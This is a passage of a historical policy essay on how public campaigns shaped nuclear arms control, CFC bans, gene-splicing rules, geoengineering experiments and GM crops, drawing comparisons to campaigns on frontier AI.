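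The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) credits the survey with persuading President Kennedy to sign the test ban. The dates make this doubtful. Children start to lose their teeth at about six, so nobody could have known the figure for children born in 1963 until about 1969. Eric Reiss, a physician from the project, presented results to the Senate after Kennedy's negotiators had agreed the treaty. PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage* reports that the findings went to Kennedy's science adviser, but also that Kennedy was already seeking a ban. The survey probably mattered more for its publicity, since it gave thousands of families a personal connection to a danger they could not see.

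Other campaigners put more direct pressure on governments. In January 1958 the Nobel-winning chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing from more than 9,000 scientists. The peace group SANE ran newspaper advertisements, and the best known showed the childcare writer Benjamin Spock looking anxiously at a small girl. On 1 November 1961 a new group, Women Strike for Peace, asked women to leave their homes and jobs for a day. The group counted 50,000 who did so, in about 60 cities.

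Public opinion had already affected President Eisenhower. When the physicist Edward Teller urged him in 1958 to keep testing, Eisenhower replied that world opinion was more powerful than even thermonuclear weapons in forcing the United States to follow certain policies. That autumn the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing while they negotiated, but no treaty required the pause. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted Kennedy to end it because they thought it delayed new weapons. The Soviet Union resumed testing first, in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later.

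### Why the treaty came in 1963

One rival explanation for the test ban is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which brought the superpowers close to war and gave both leaders a reason to show that they could agree on something. Their negotiators had been stuck on inspections. Instruments of the time could not always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept no more than three. In July 1963 the two sides and Britain stopped trying to ban underground tests and agreed within ten days to ban all other tests, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

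The superpowers also wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, show that American officials had valued a test ban for this reason since the 1950s. Richard Rhodes, a historian quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but slowed the spread of weapons by making tests much more expensive.

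The crisis explains the treaty's date better than public pressure does, because protests had gone on for years without producing a treaty. But the crisis cannot explain why governments had started negotiating about tests in 1958. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* says fear of fallout forced the negotiations, and Eisenhower's reply to Teller supports this. The treaty's content fits both explanations, since the tests that spread the most fallout were also the easiest to detect.

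Some of the people involved thought the campaigners had been essential. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser and one of the experts behind the later ABM Treaty, gave Women Strike for Peace, SANE and Pauling the main credit for moving Kennedy towards the test ban, ahead of the arms controllers inside the government. His account is stronger evidence than the campaigners' own claims because he was one of those arms controllers, though he sympathised with the campaigners' aims.

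Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had helped to found SANE, was both a campaigner and an informal diplomat. He visited Khrushchev twice and carried messages between him and Kennedy. Once the test ban treaty had been negotiated, it needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and letters to Congress ran heavily against it. To get past this veto point, Kennedy turned to public pressure and encouraged Cousins to organise a citizens' committee in favour of the treaty. He also had to win over the Joint Chiefs, which he did by promising them a vigorous programme of underground tests. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

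According to PeaceVoice, the average level of strontium-90 in baby teeth fell by half in about four years. In *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, Burr and Montford consider the treaty a major success for public health. But the United States carried out about twice as many tests after the treaty as before it. Nearly all of the later tests were underground, and some still leaked. In December 1970, the Baneberry test in Nevada sent up a radioactive cloud 8,000 feet high, although the bomb was hundreds of feet underground. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) includes a photograph of the cloud.

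Most of the public lost interest once the fallout had gone. The historian Paul Boyer described the years from 1963 to 1980 as a move "from activism to apathy". The superpowers built thousands more warheads in that time, but the remaining danger was harder to campaign against once the visible harm had ended.

### The Nuclear Freeze

Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, made the demand that revived the movement. In December 1979, several American peace groups wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did. Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree if both countries had to stop. She proposed that both sides "freeze" the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons.

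The historian Lawrence Wittner documents public support for the nuclear freeze movement in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for a freeze. On 12 June, nearly a million people demonstrated in New York, the largest political rally in American history at the time. Ten states held referendums that autumn and nine approved the freeze. In 1983 polls, an average of 72% favoured a freeze and 20% opposed it.

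The Reagan administration took the campaign seriously. Its communications director, David Gergen, recalled a widespread view that the freeze was "a dagger pointed at the heart" of its defence programme. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, led a group from the military, the CIA and other agencies that travelled the country to argue against the freeze. Reagan alleged that foreign agents had helped to start it, though the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union was directing the movement.

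In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149. The resolution had no legal force, and three weeks later the House voted to fund flight tests of the MX, a new long-range missile. Some members evidently saw that they could please the movement without giving up the weapons. The Senate rejected a similar resolution. In 1984 the Democrats put the freeze in their platform, but Reagan won 49 states. The movement then shrank quickly, and no government ever adopted the freeze as Forsberg had proposed it.

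Wittner nevertheless regards the campaign as a success, pointing first to Reagan's language. In April 1982, soon after two senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began to say that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and he told protesters against nuclear war that he was with them. In autumn 1983, he told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons.

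This remark is good evidence that Reagan had the protests in mind, but he had disliked nuclear weapons before the movement existed. A preview of *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, also alarmed him that autumn. The film may owe something to the movement, because public fear had made the subject attractive to broadcasters.

### How a slogan became a treaty

Protest is most clearly linked to the INF Treaty in western Europe. The Soviet Union had aimed new SS-20 missiles at the region, and NATO planned to install American cruise and Pershing missiles there in response. Hundreds of thousands of Europeans demonstrated. According to Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, the protests worried European leaders, who pressed Reagan to reopen talks with Moscow.

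In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", in which NATO would not install its missiles if the Soviet Union removed all of its own. Several officials later said they had chosen this offer because they expected Moscow to refuse it, which would let NATO install the missiles and blame the Russians. The offer was also meant to calm the protests. On the evening Reagan announced it, Richard Burt of the State Department told the British activist Mary Kaldor that the idea had come from the protesters' banners, which read "No cruise, no Pershing, no SS-20".

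Moscow did refuse, and its negotiators walked out after NATO installed the first missiles in late 1983. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, signalled at a summit in 1986 that he could accept the zero option, and early the next year he stopped insisting that the United States also limit its planned missile defences. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed the INF Treaty, which led to the destruction of nearly 2,700 missiles. American officials could not easily reject a proposal they had been making in public for six years.

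Many historians give Gorbachev most of the credit. The Soviet economy was struggling to support a huge military, and he wanted calmer relations with the West so that he could reform it. But the economy was also weak under his predecessors, who refused the same offer, so economic weakness alone is a poor explanation and it mattered who was in charge. Wittner replies that Gorbachev had absorbed some of the Western peace movement's ideas, and Gorbachev did say that his "new thinking" drew on the demands of doctors, scientists and anti-war groups. However, politicians have reasons to flatter foreign activists, and his statement does not show what he would have done without them.

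Reagan's admirers argue instead that the treaty vindicated the policy the protesters had opposed. On this view, Gorbachev gave up the SS-20s to remove American missiles that could reach Soviet targets within minutes. If the protesters had prevented NATO from installing those missiles, Reagan would have had less to trade. The European campaigners had wanted both sides' missiles gone, and by this argument they got that because they failed to stop the NATO deployment, which was the fight they cared about most. An account in The Nation describes how the treaty confused members of the German Green Party for this reason.

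The freeze campaign's influence is even harder to judge. *Economic pressures and the INF Treaty*, by the American campaign group NuclearBan.US, says that US nuclear policy did not change at all between 1981 and 1984, and that the peace movement had nearly collapsed by the time the treaty came. This overlooks Reagan's return to negotiations. In *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argues that protest helped push American presidents into talks, which fits the evidence better. Getting a president to negotiate is a smaller achievement than getting an agreement, but a domestic movement can do it without the other side's help.

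Peterson (2011), in *Peace through strength*, complains that historians of Reagan mostly play down the threat the freeze posed to him, while former members of the freeze movement wrote much of its history. Wittner's broadest claim, that a worldwide citizens' campaign was the main cause of nuclear arms control, goes beyond what these two episodes support. Protest did much to get governments to consider a test ban and the zero option, but each became a treaty only when a Soviet leader wanted it.

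### Kazakhstan and Sweden

The Soviet Union carried out more than 450 nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. After 1963 the tests were underground, but two released radioactive gas in February 1989. Meduza's *Long live the test ban* (2024) reports that a pilot from a nearby air base told the poet Olzhas Suleimenov about the leaks. On 26 February Suleimenov went on television to read poetry but instead called for a public meeting. Some 5,000 people came two days later and founded the Nevada-Semipalatinsk movement, which gathered more than a million signatures in about a month.

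*'Nevada-Semipalatinsk' Antinuclear Movement (Kazakhstan, USSR), Chronology of the Movement 1989-1990* (Wilson Center, 1990), the movement's own record, shows that protest did not stop nuclear testing immediately. The army resumed testing in July 1989 after a five-month gap, then tested again in September and twice in October. By then the coal miners of Karaganda were threatening to strike. The test on 19 October was the last at the Semipalatinsk site. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Kazakhs stop nuclear testing*, the Soviet Union later admitted cancelling 11 of the 18 tests planned for 1989 because of the movement.

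This is better evidence of influence than either treaty, because the schedule shows what the army intended before anyone protested. But Gorbachev had already suspended all Soviet tests for 18 months from 1985, so he may not have needed much persuading. His policy of openness also allowed Suleimenov to speak on television and the protesters to gather. A few years earlier, the authorities would probably have arrested them.

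The movement also had allies in office. Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, supported its demands, and Nursultan Nazarbayev, Kazakhstan's leader, quietly encouraged it. When Moscow offered to close the site by 1993 after 27 more tests, the activists refused. Nazarbayev closed it on 29 August 1991, a week after the failed coup in Moscow had left the Soviet government too weak to object. *Kazakhstan Marks 36 Years Since the Last Nuclear Test at the Polygon* (Sorbello and Fisk, 2025) calls the closure an easy political win for him and quotes a historian who thinks his role has overshadowed that of the protesters.

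Sweden began researching nuclear weapons after 1945 and had much of the knowledge it needed for a bomb by the late 1950s, but it never built one. At first many Swedes, including leaders of the governing Social Democrats, favoured having a bomb. The party's women's federation came out against it in 1956, and the Action Group against Swedish Nuclear Bombs began campaigning in 1958. The Social Democrats were so divided that Prime Minister Tage Erlander put off the decision and allowed only research that he could describe as defensive. During the delay public opinion turned against the bomb, and in 1968 Sweden signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

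Protest was only one reason Sweden did not build a nuclear bomb. The bomb was expensive, parts of the armed forces preferred to spend the money on aircraft and tanks, and a small arsenal might have made Sweden a target. The campaigners also had an advantage that opponents of AI lack, because Sweden would not get a bomb unless its government decided to build one. They could succeed by making that decision awkward enough for the government to keep postponing it.

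### The treaties in 2026

Much of the nuclear arms control that the superpowers agreed during and after the Cold War has ended. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads. The American government says any new agreement must include China, whose stockpile has grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads, according to RFE/RL.

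On 19 November the leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, a phrase Reagan began using in 1982. They also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they announced no arms control talks and set no timetable. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the result "useful but woefully insufficient". The phrase has outlasted the treaties that followed it, perhaps because repeating it does not prevent a leader from building more missiles.

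The Partial Test Ban Treaty is still in force, and no country has tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since China did in 1980. A 1996 treaty would also ban underground tests. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) counts 179 countries that have ratified it, but it cannot take effect until several others do, including the United States and China. In late 2025 President Trump ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, but it was unclear whether he meant explosions or missile launches, as Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*. In August the UN's disarmament chief was still warning against a return to explosive testing, Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*.

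### What the campaigns had in common

| | Visible harm | Allies in office | Demand | Rival's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban | Fallout in milk and teeth | Kennedy and Wiesner | Stop testing | Khrushchev accepted a partial ban |
| Nuclear Freeze | Nothing new, but a growing fear of war | Many in the House, not the president | Both sides stop where they are | No agreement until Gorbachev, and then on something else |
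| Kazakhstan | Leaks of radioactive gas | Nazarbayev and Shevardnadze | Close the site | Not needed |
| Sweden | None at home | Part of the governing party | No Swedish bomb | Not needed |

The campaigns with the clearest results had powerful allies, and all four had a simple demand. A visible harm helped but was not essential. But the four cases were chosen because something changed, so they cannot show that these conditions are enough. Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament could point to the same fallout, had a simple demand and drew tens of thousands of people to its marches. In 1960 it won a vote at the Labour Party's conference. The party's leader, Hugh Gaitskell, fought the decision and reversed it a year later, and Britain still has nuclear weapons.

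Campaigns on frontier AI most resemble the nuclear campaigns in their demands. "Freeze AI" is as simple as Forsberg's proposal, but a freeze on AI would be harder to verify because governments cannot tell from abroad what a data centre is training, whereas they could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from thousands of miles away. Like the nuclear freeze campaign, the AI campaigns have so far faced a hostile president but had many sympathetic legislators. The visible harms of AI are mostly local or economic. If companies or governments fixed those, support for action on the more extreme risks might fade, as interest in the arms race did after 1963.

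The condition most in doubt is a rival willing to agree. Countries outside the race to build frontier AI could give it up alone, as Sweden gave up the bomb, but this would do little to slow the United States or China. There are signs that the leading powers might agree on something narrower. A week before the Shenzhen summit, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a report that the three countries were discussing limits on AI in their nuclear arsenals. Such an agreement would resemble the bargain of 1963, in that each country would give up a use of the technology that frightens all of them and keep developing the rest.

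## Public pressure on CFCs, gene splicing and geoengineering experiments

Campaigners against nuclear weapons could succeed only if governments gave up something they badly wanted. In three disputes over civilian technology, the public had easier targets. Shoppers could stop buying spray cans, a city council could regulate local laboratories, and an Indigenous organisation could write to the company due to launch a research balloon. The technologies were also at different stages. Millions of homes already contained chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gene splicing was a new laboratory technique, and scientists had barely begun to test geoengineering outdoors. The three cases help to show whether the public has more influence before a technology spreads.

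### Spray cans and the ozone layer

CFCs, which chemists developed as refrigerants around 1930, do not burn, poison people or react with much else. By the early 1970s manufacturers used them in refrigerators, foam and above all spray cans. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that this stability made CFCs dangerous. The gases would survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them up and release chlorine atoms. Chlorine (Cl) destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

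Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step releases the chlorine atom again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, but in 1974 nobody had measured any damage to the ozone layer.

Many Americans stopped buying spray cans. In June 1975 Oregon passed the first state ban on CFC sprays, and Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, said it would stop using CFCs. Richard Benedick, who later led the American negotiators on ozone, wrote that the American market for sprays shrank by nearly two-thirds before any federal ban. The federal ban came in 1978 and covered almost all CFC sprays.

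By then the National Academy of Sciences had largely supported Molina and Rowland, so the government might have acted without pressure from shoppers. But western Europe had the same evidence and did much less. Most British and French shoppers went on buying sprays, and in 1980 the European Community agreed to cut the use of CFCs in them by only 30%. Both had powerful CFC producers, and the biggest, DuPont, was American, so the American public's reaction is a plausible reason for the difference.

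It helped that people could give up CFC sprays very easily. A roll-on deodorant worked just as well, and manufacturers could fill their cans with butane or propane, which were cheaper than CFCs. The CFCs in refrigerators were harder to replace. After the ban most people lost interest, much as they had in the arms race after the 1963 test ban. Other uses of CFCs kept growing, and DuPont stopped most of its research into alternatives.

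Two events in the mid-1980s revived the issue. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group, sued the Environmental Protection Agency in 1984 for failing to regulate the remaining uses of CFCs, and won a deadline for a decision. In May 1985, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the century.

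DuPont had publicly backed international limits in 1986, and its critics point out that it had good commercial reasons. The lawsuit made new American rules likely, and a treaty would bind DuPont's foreign competitors too. Limits would also create a market for substitutes, which were too expensive to compete with CFCs. But self-interest does not fully explain DuPont's decisions. It had no finished substitute for most uses in 1986, and it still opposed a complete phase-out in early March 1988. Later that month a panel led by NASA reported that ozone was declining over the northern hemisphere as well, and within days DuPont said it would stop making CFCs.

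Governments had an unusually easy decision to make on CFCs. In a 2007 comparison of the ozone and climate treaties, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cited an official estimate that the Montreal cuts would cost the United States $21 billion. The country would gain about $1.4 trillion, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths, even if no other country made cuts. A government that believes figures like these can act without trusting its rivals to do the same. Very few governments believe they would benefit from slowing AI regardless of what other countries do.

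Consumers probably deserve much of the credit for the 1978 American ban, but less for the treaty, which owed more to scientists, the lawsuit and industry's change of mind. They mattered again in Britain, which had resisted strict controls. In 1988 Friends of the Earth told shoppers which sprays were free of CFCs and threatened a boycott of the rest, and the largest manufacturers promised to stop using the gases by the end of 1989. Britain then hosted the 1990 meeting where governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely. But by then Margaret Thatcher, who had trained as a chemist, was also taking the scientists' warnings seriously, and the British producer ICI was developing substitutes.

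### From Asilomar to Cambridge

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA or gene splicing. They worried they might give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or put a cancer-causing gene into a harmless microbe. Paul Berg of Stanford and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to pause some experiments, and most complied. In February 1975 a larger group met at Asilomar in California and proposed safety measures. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) based the rules it issued in June 1976 on these proposals.

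In *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser describe the Asilomar meeting as a small part of a much longer negotiation. They disagree with the common view that it proves scientists can govern themselves. Nearly everyone at Asilomar was a life scientist, and the NIH rules applied only to research the NIH funded. Gene-splicing experiments needed only a laboratory bench, so they took place in ordinary university buildings, near neighbours who had not agreed to them.

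On the evening the NIH announced its rules, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a special hearing on gene splicing. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) are in the city. "No one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake," Vellucci said, and he wanted the public to take a major role in the debate. The city set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to work out local rules. If the board could not agree on rules that satisfied the council, the city might ban the research altogether.

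The board met in public twice a week throughout the autumn of 1976. Scientists from Harvard and MIT explained their planned experiments to people outside the field, and the board held public debates between supporters of competing safety rules. It accepted that the research could continue but wanted more protection than the NIH required, including a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. The council passed an ordinance in February 1977, two years after Asilomar. The scientists had concentrated on how to contain each kind of experiment, while the residents also wanted someone to check that the laboratories were containing them.

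Aidinoff and Kaiser list six places besides Cambridge, including Ann Arbor, Princeton and San Diego, where civic groups debated the federal rules instead of just adopting them. They think scientists cannot expect to set the limits alone, because they have been bad at predicting how the rest of society will react to their work. In 1939, for example, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded some journals to hold back papers on nuclear fission so that Germany could not use them. Soviet physicists noticed that the papers had stopped appearing, concluded that a bomb must be possible, and pressed their government harder to take the matter seriously.

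Cambridge later became such a centre of biotechnology that people called it "Genetown". Aidinoff and Kaiser believe public participation was essential because it built trust. That is hard to establish from one city, since companies would have wanted to be near Harvard and MIT anyway. It is safer to conclude that strict local rules and months of argument did not drive the industry away, which still counts against the view that any public veto paralyses progress.

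The board had two advantages over most of the official consultations on AI. It considered a narrow question, as Ireland's assembly on abortion did, and the city council could refuse permission, as Oakland's council can for police surveillance technology.

### SPICE: a hose, a balloon and a patent

Large volcanic eruptions cool the planet for a year or two because they put particles into the stratosphere that reflect sunlight. Stratospheric aerosol injection, a form of solar geoengineering (the deliberate reflection of sunlight to cool the Earth), would imitate this effect to offset some global warming. Opponents fear that it would damage the ozone layer and disrupt weather patterns, and that the hope of a technical fix would weaken efforts to cut emissions.

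A British university project called SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) planned one of the first outdoor geoengineering tests. Cressey reported in *Canceled* (2012) that the team wanted to pump about 150 litres of water, roughly two bathtubs full, up a one-kilometre hose attached to a balloon. The team wanted to learn how the balloon and hose moved in the wind. The test would have released no reflective particles.

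The funders had expected controversy and built a checkpoint, called a stage gate, into the project. According to Jinnah and Dove (2025), in *Solar radiation management*, the team had to meet five criteria before it could receive the money for the test. These covered safety, regulatory compliance, clear communication, consideration of how people might later use the technology, and public engagement. A panel of natural and social scientists and one member of a non-governmental organisation advised the funders on whether the team had met the criteria.

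The team announced the test in September 2011 and planned to carry it out in October. On 26 September the funders took the panel's advice and postponed it to allow more public engagement. Later that day the campaign organisation ETC Group published an open letter against what it called the "Trojan hose". More than 50 groups eventually signed the letter. It came too late to cause the postponement, though the organisers already knew that such groups would object. Scientific American's *U.K. Geoengineering Tests Delayed until Spring* reported the delay three weeks after the project's leader, Matthew Watson, told journalists that he understood why people might find the subject alarming.

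The people involved cancelled the test in spring 2012 and gave different reasons, one of which was a patent application. Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer on the team, and Peter Davidson, a consultant who had advised at the workshop where SPICE began, had applied to patent a similar delivery system before the project existed. Most of the team learned the details only a year into the work. Cressey reported that nobody had accused anyone of acting improperly, but Watson called the application a potentially significant conflict of interest.

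In his full statement, reposted in the discussion *Geoengineering experiment cancelled amid patent row* (Carana, 2012), Watson also mentioned the lack of international rules and the time that proper engagement would take. The test was supposed to supply data for the team's computer models, so its value fell with every month of delay, and a further postponement would have amounted to cancellation. Hunt said more bluntly in Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled* that the main funder had never given permission to go ahead and that the team had "had enough of waiting".

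Fondazione Bassetti (2013) emphasises that the SPICE team chose to cancel the test and was not ordered to. Hunt's account is compatible with this, because the team gave up on a test that its funder had not approved. Public pressure worked mainly in advance, because the funders delayed the test when they expected objections. The patent came to light during the delay, which also made the results less useful. If the team had pumped its water in October 2011 as planned, the dispute over the patent would have come too late to stop the test.

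### SCoPEx: the letter from the Saami Council

Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) went further than SPICE. David Keith and Frank Keutsch designed it to release between 100 grams and two kilograms of particles, mainly calcium carbonate, about 20 kilometres up. Instruments on a balloon with propellers would then measure how the particles spread, so that the team could check its computer simulations.

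The researchers first had to test the balloon. They had trouble finding an American operator during the pandemic, so they arranged a flight for June 2021 with the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation near Kiruna, in far northern Sweden. The Keutsch Group said the balloon would not carry equipment for releasing particles. In 2019 Harvard had appointed an independent advisory committee to oversee the project, and the researchers asked it to decide about the flight by 15 February 2021. The Swedish Space Corporation made the committee's approval a condition of flying in its *Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University*.

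Kiruna is in the homeland of the Sámi, an Indigenous people some of whom herd reindeer there. Nobody from the project had consulted them. *Dimming the midnight sun* (Oksanen, 2023) describes how the Saami Council, which represents Sámi organisations in four countries, heard of the flight that February from the Indigenous Environmental Network and the ETC Group. Environmental groups had already written to the Swedish government. Their *Letter to the Swedish government on planned SCoPEx test flight* (Geoengineering Monitor) acknowledged that the flight would only test equipment, but objected that its purpose was to prepare for a later release of particles.

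The Saami Council, together with Swedish environmental organisations, sent its own letter on 24 February 2021, titled *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights*. Their main complaints were that the technology could have catastrophic consequences and that the project had not consulted the Sámi or Swedish society. They also complained that almost everyone on the advisory committee lived in the United States.

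On 31 March, five weeks later, the Swedish Space Corporation cancelled the flight. Goering (2021) reported the same day that it had acted under pressure from Indigenous and environmental groups. The corporation said scientists were divided over geoengineering, according to *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021). Harvard's committee had meanwhile recommended that no SCoPEx research take place in Sweden until the public there had been consulted. The decision to cancel was the corporation's, although SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments* attributes it to the Swedish government.

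Without the letter, the flight would very probably have gone ahead. It had a date, a launch site and a willing operator, and no technical problem or conflict of interest appeared in those five weeks. The main reason for doubt is that the advisory committee, which had already drafted a plan for public engagement, might have asked for a delay anyway. But the committee had existed since 2019 and had not insisted that anyone speak to the Sámi before the researchers chose Kiruna.

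The formal end of SCoPEx three years later is harder to credit to the campaigners. The researchers told the committee in August 2023 that they had suspended work. Shaw and Stock's *An Update on SCoPEx* reports that Keutsch announced on 18 March 2024 that he was no longer pursuing the experiment. *Another defeat for solar geoengineering* (2024), by the ETC Group, called this a victory for civil society and Indigenous peoples, and the Saami Council welcomed it. Keutsch told Scientific American, in *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down*, that it was time to focus on other research. Jinnah and Dove mention technical problems as well as public engagement. Keith had also left Harvard for Chicago in 2023. The letter made the project wait for a public discussion in Sweden that never took place.

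Better consultation might have led to a different result. Oksanen contrasts SCoPEx with an Australian experiment that tried to brighten clouds over the Great Barrier Reef. The Australian researchers asked the local Indigenous organisation for consent, and it agreed and sent an observer. The comparison is imperfect because they hoped to protect a reef that local people valued, while many Sámi would have rejected any attempt to dim the sun. Åsa Larsson Blind, the Saami Council's vice president, said the idea went against the council's view of how humans should treat nature, an objection that applies even to a balloon carrying no particles.

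### Researchers who became less open

A former chair of the SCoPEx committee writes in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* (2024) that Harvard created the committee when the project was already several years old, so it looked like an afterthought and could not influence the early choices. The committee and the researchers also never agreed on who should lead the public engagement. Afterwards, one of the lead researchers said, "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way".

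In April 2024 another team, made up mainly of University of Washington researchers, began spraying sea salt from the deck of an old aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to study how to brighten clouds. City staff had given permission, but the team did not publicise the work beforehand because it feared that critics would try to stop it. Residents and campaigners learned of it from the *New York Times* and complained to the city council, which voted to end the experiment. Cambridge's scientists, by contrast, had spent an autumn explaining themselves to a council that could have banned their work, and were able to continue.

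Two cities fifty years apart cannot prove that openness works, especially since SCoPEx was fairly open and also failed. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* warns that public experiments have met strong resistance while similar work has advanced in less visible settings. Some of that work is commercial. Stardust, a private company, has raised tens of millions of dollars to develop a system for reflecting sunlight, and an economist quoted in Temple's *How one controversial startup hopes to cool the planet* worries that its investors could end up setting the timetable. Campaigners can embarrass a university more easily than a private company, so their success against universities may have left more of the field to companies.

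Public pressure can also rest on a false belief. Tennessee banned solar geoengineering in 2024, and legislators in many other states have proposed similar laws. Jinnah and Dove trace these bills to the "chemtrail" conspiracy theory, which holds that aircraft are already spraying harmful chemicals. The environmental groups that opposed SCoPEx may welcome such a ban, but the legislators adopted it for different reasons.

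### Whether earlier pressure works better

Oksanen reports that Indigenous groups try to say no early because, once developers have spent a lot of money, they cite that spending as a reason to continue. Past spending would make projects harder to stop even if developers thought only about future profits. Suppose a company expects to spend £1 billion on research and factories, then earn £1.2 billion from sales after running costs. Before it spends anything, campaigners can stop the project by convincing it that protests will cost it more than £200 million in earnings. Once it has spent the £1 billion, it will keep going as long as it can still earn anything, so campaigners would have to threaten the whole £1.2 billion, six times as much.

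The geoengineering cases fit this pattern. SPICE had a grant of £1.6 million, SCoPEx had not yet flown, and no customers depended on either. But projects at this stage are also easy to cancel because few people want them much, and a cancelled experiment can return under another name or in another country. Campaigners who apply pressure early also face their own version of the Collingridge dilemma. They must act before anyone knows how dangerous the technology is, and stopping an experiment can prolong that ignorance. Cambridge handled the problem better by acting early but setting conditions that it could later tighten or relax.

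CFCs are the main evidence that public pressure can also work after a technology is in wide use. The treaty came 13 years after the first warning, when the gases were already in refrigerators all over the world. The public got its quickest result by targeting the use of CFCs that people could most easily give up. Manufacturers accepted the end of CFCs more readily once they expected to sell substitutes to the same customers.

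The history of the lie detector shows what can happen when neither condition holds. John Larson, a police officer and student of physiology, developed a version of the polygraph in 1921, and it became popular before anyone had shown that it worked. American courts soon began to reject its results as evidence, but employers kept using it, and by 1983 companies were giving more than a million tests a year to screen workers. Aidinoff and Kaiser regard facial recognition as a modern equivalent, since American police can buy it without any general standard or oversight. They do not mention that in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from using lie detectors. That law shows that legislators can restrict a particular use of a technology long after it has become common.

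AI is already widely used, so campaigners who want to restrict existing products are probably in the same position as the ozone campaigners after 1974. They are more likely to win limits on particular uses, such as facial recognition by the police, than to persuade people to give up AI altogether. Frontier models are different because each one is a new investment. Before training starts, the company has not paid for it and nobody depends on the model. But the company may already have bought the chips and built the data centres, which make the next model cheaper to produce and harder to abandon. By the logic of the £1 billion example, the best time to press a company is before it invests in chips and data centres.

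## GM crops and German nuclear power: what public opposition cost and protected

Public pressure can succeed and still leave people worse off. Opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe and of nuclear power in Germany clearly changed what governments did, and economists have since tried to measure the results. Critics of letting the public slow technology see both as expensive cases of resistance acting as inertia. The opponents believe they prevented harm, which is harder to measure because it never happened.

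### How Europe turned against GM crops

In the mid-1980s few Europeans knew what genetic modification was, and their governments had almost no rules on it until 1990. Green campaigners questioned its safety throughout the 1980s with little effect.

Three events within a year changed this. In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease, after years of assurances that beef was safe. Later that year, shipments of American soya containing unlabelled GM beans began to reach European ports. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. BSE had taught people to distrust official promises about food, and Dolly put genetics on the front pages, though neither had anything to do with GM soya. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France and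 from 51% to 81% in Greece.

Campaigners managed this without huge crowds. Some blocked ships, and others dressed as superheroes and took over a Monsanto office. Activists also dug up trial crops, often in secret, to make experiments too expensive to run. Friends of the Earth concentrated on supermarkets. The British frozen-food chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and the other large chains had followed by spring 1999. The chains lost little by dropping GM soya, because it offered shoppers no benefit they would notice. But they also withdrew a GM tomato purée that had sold well since 1996, when it was clearly labelled and cheaper than its rivals.

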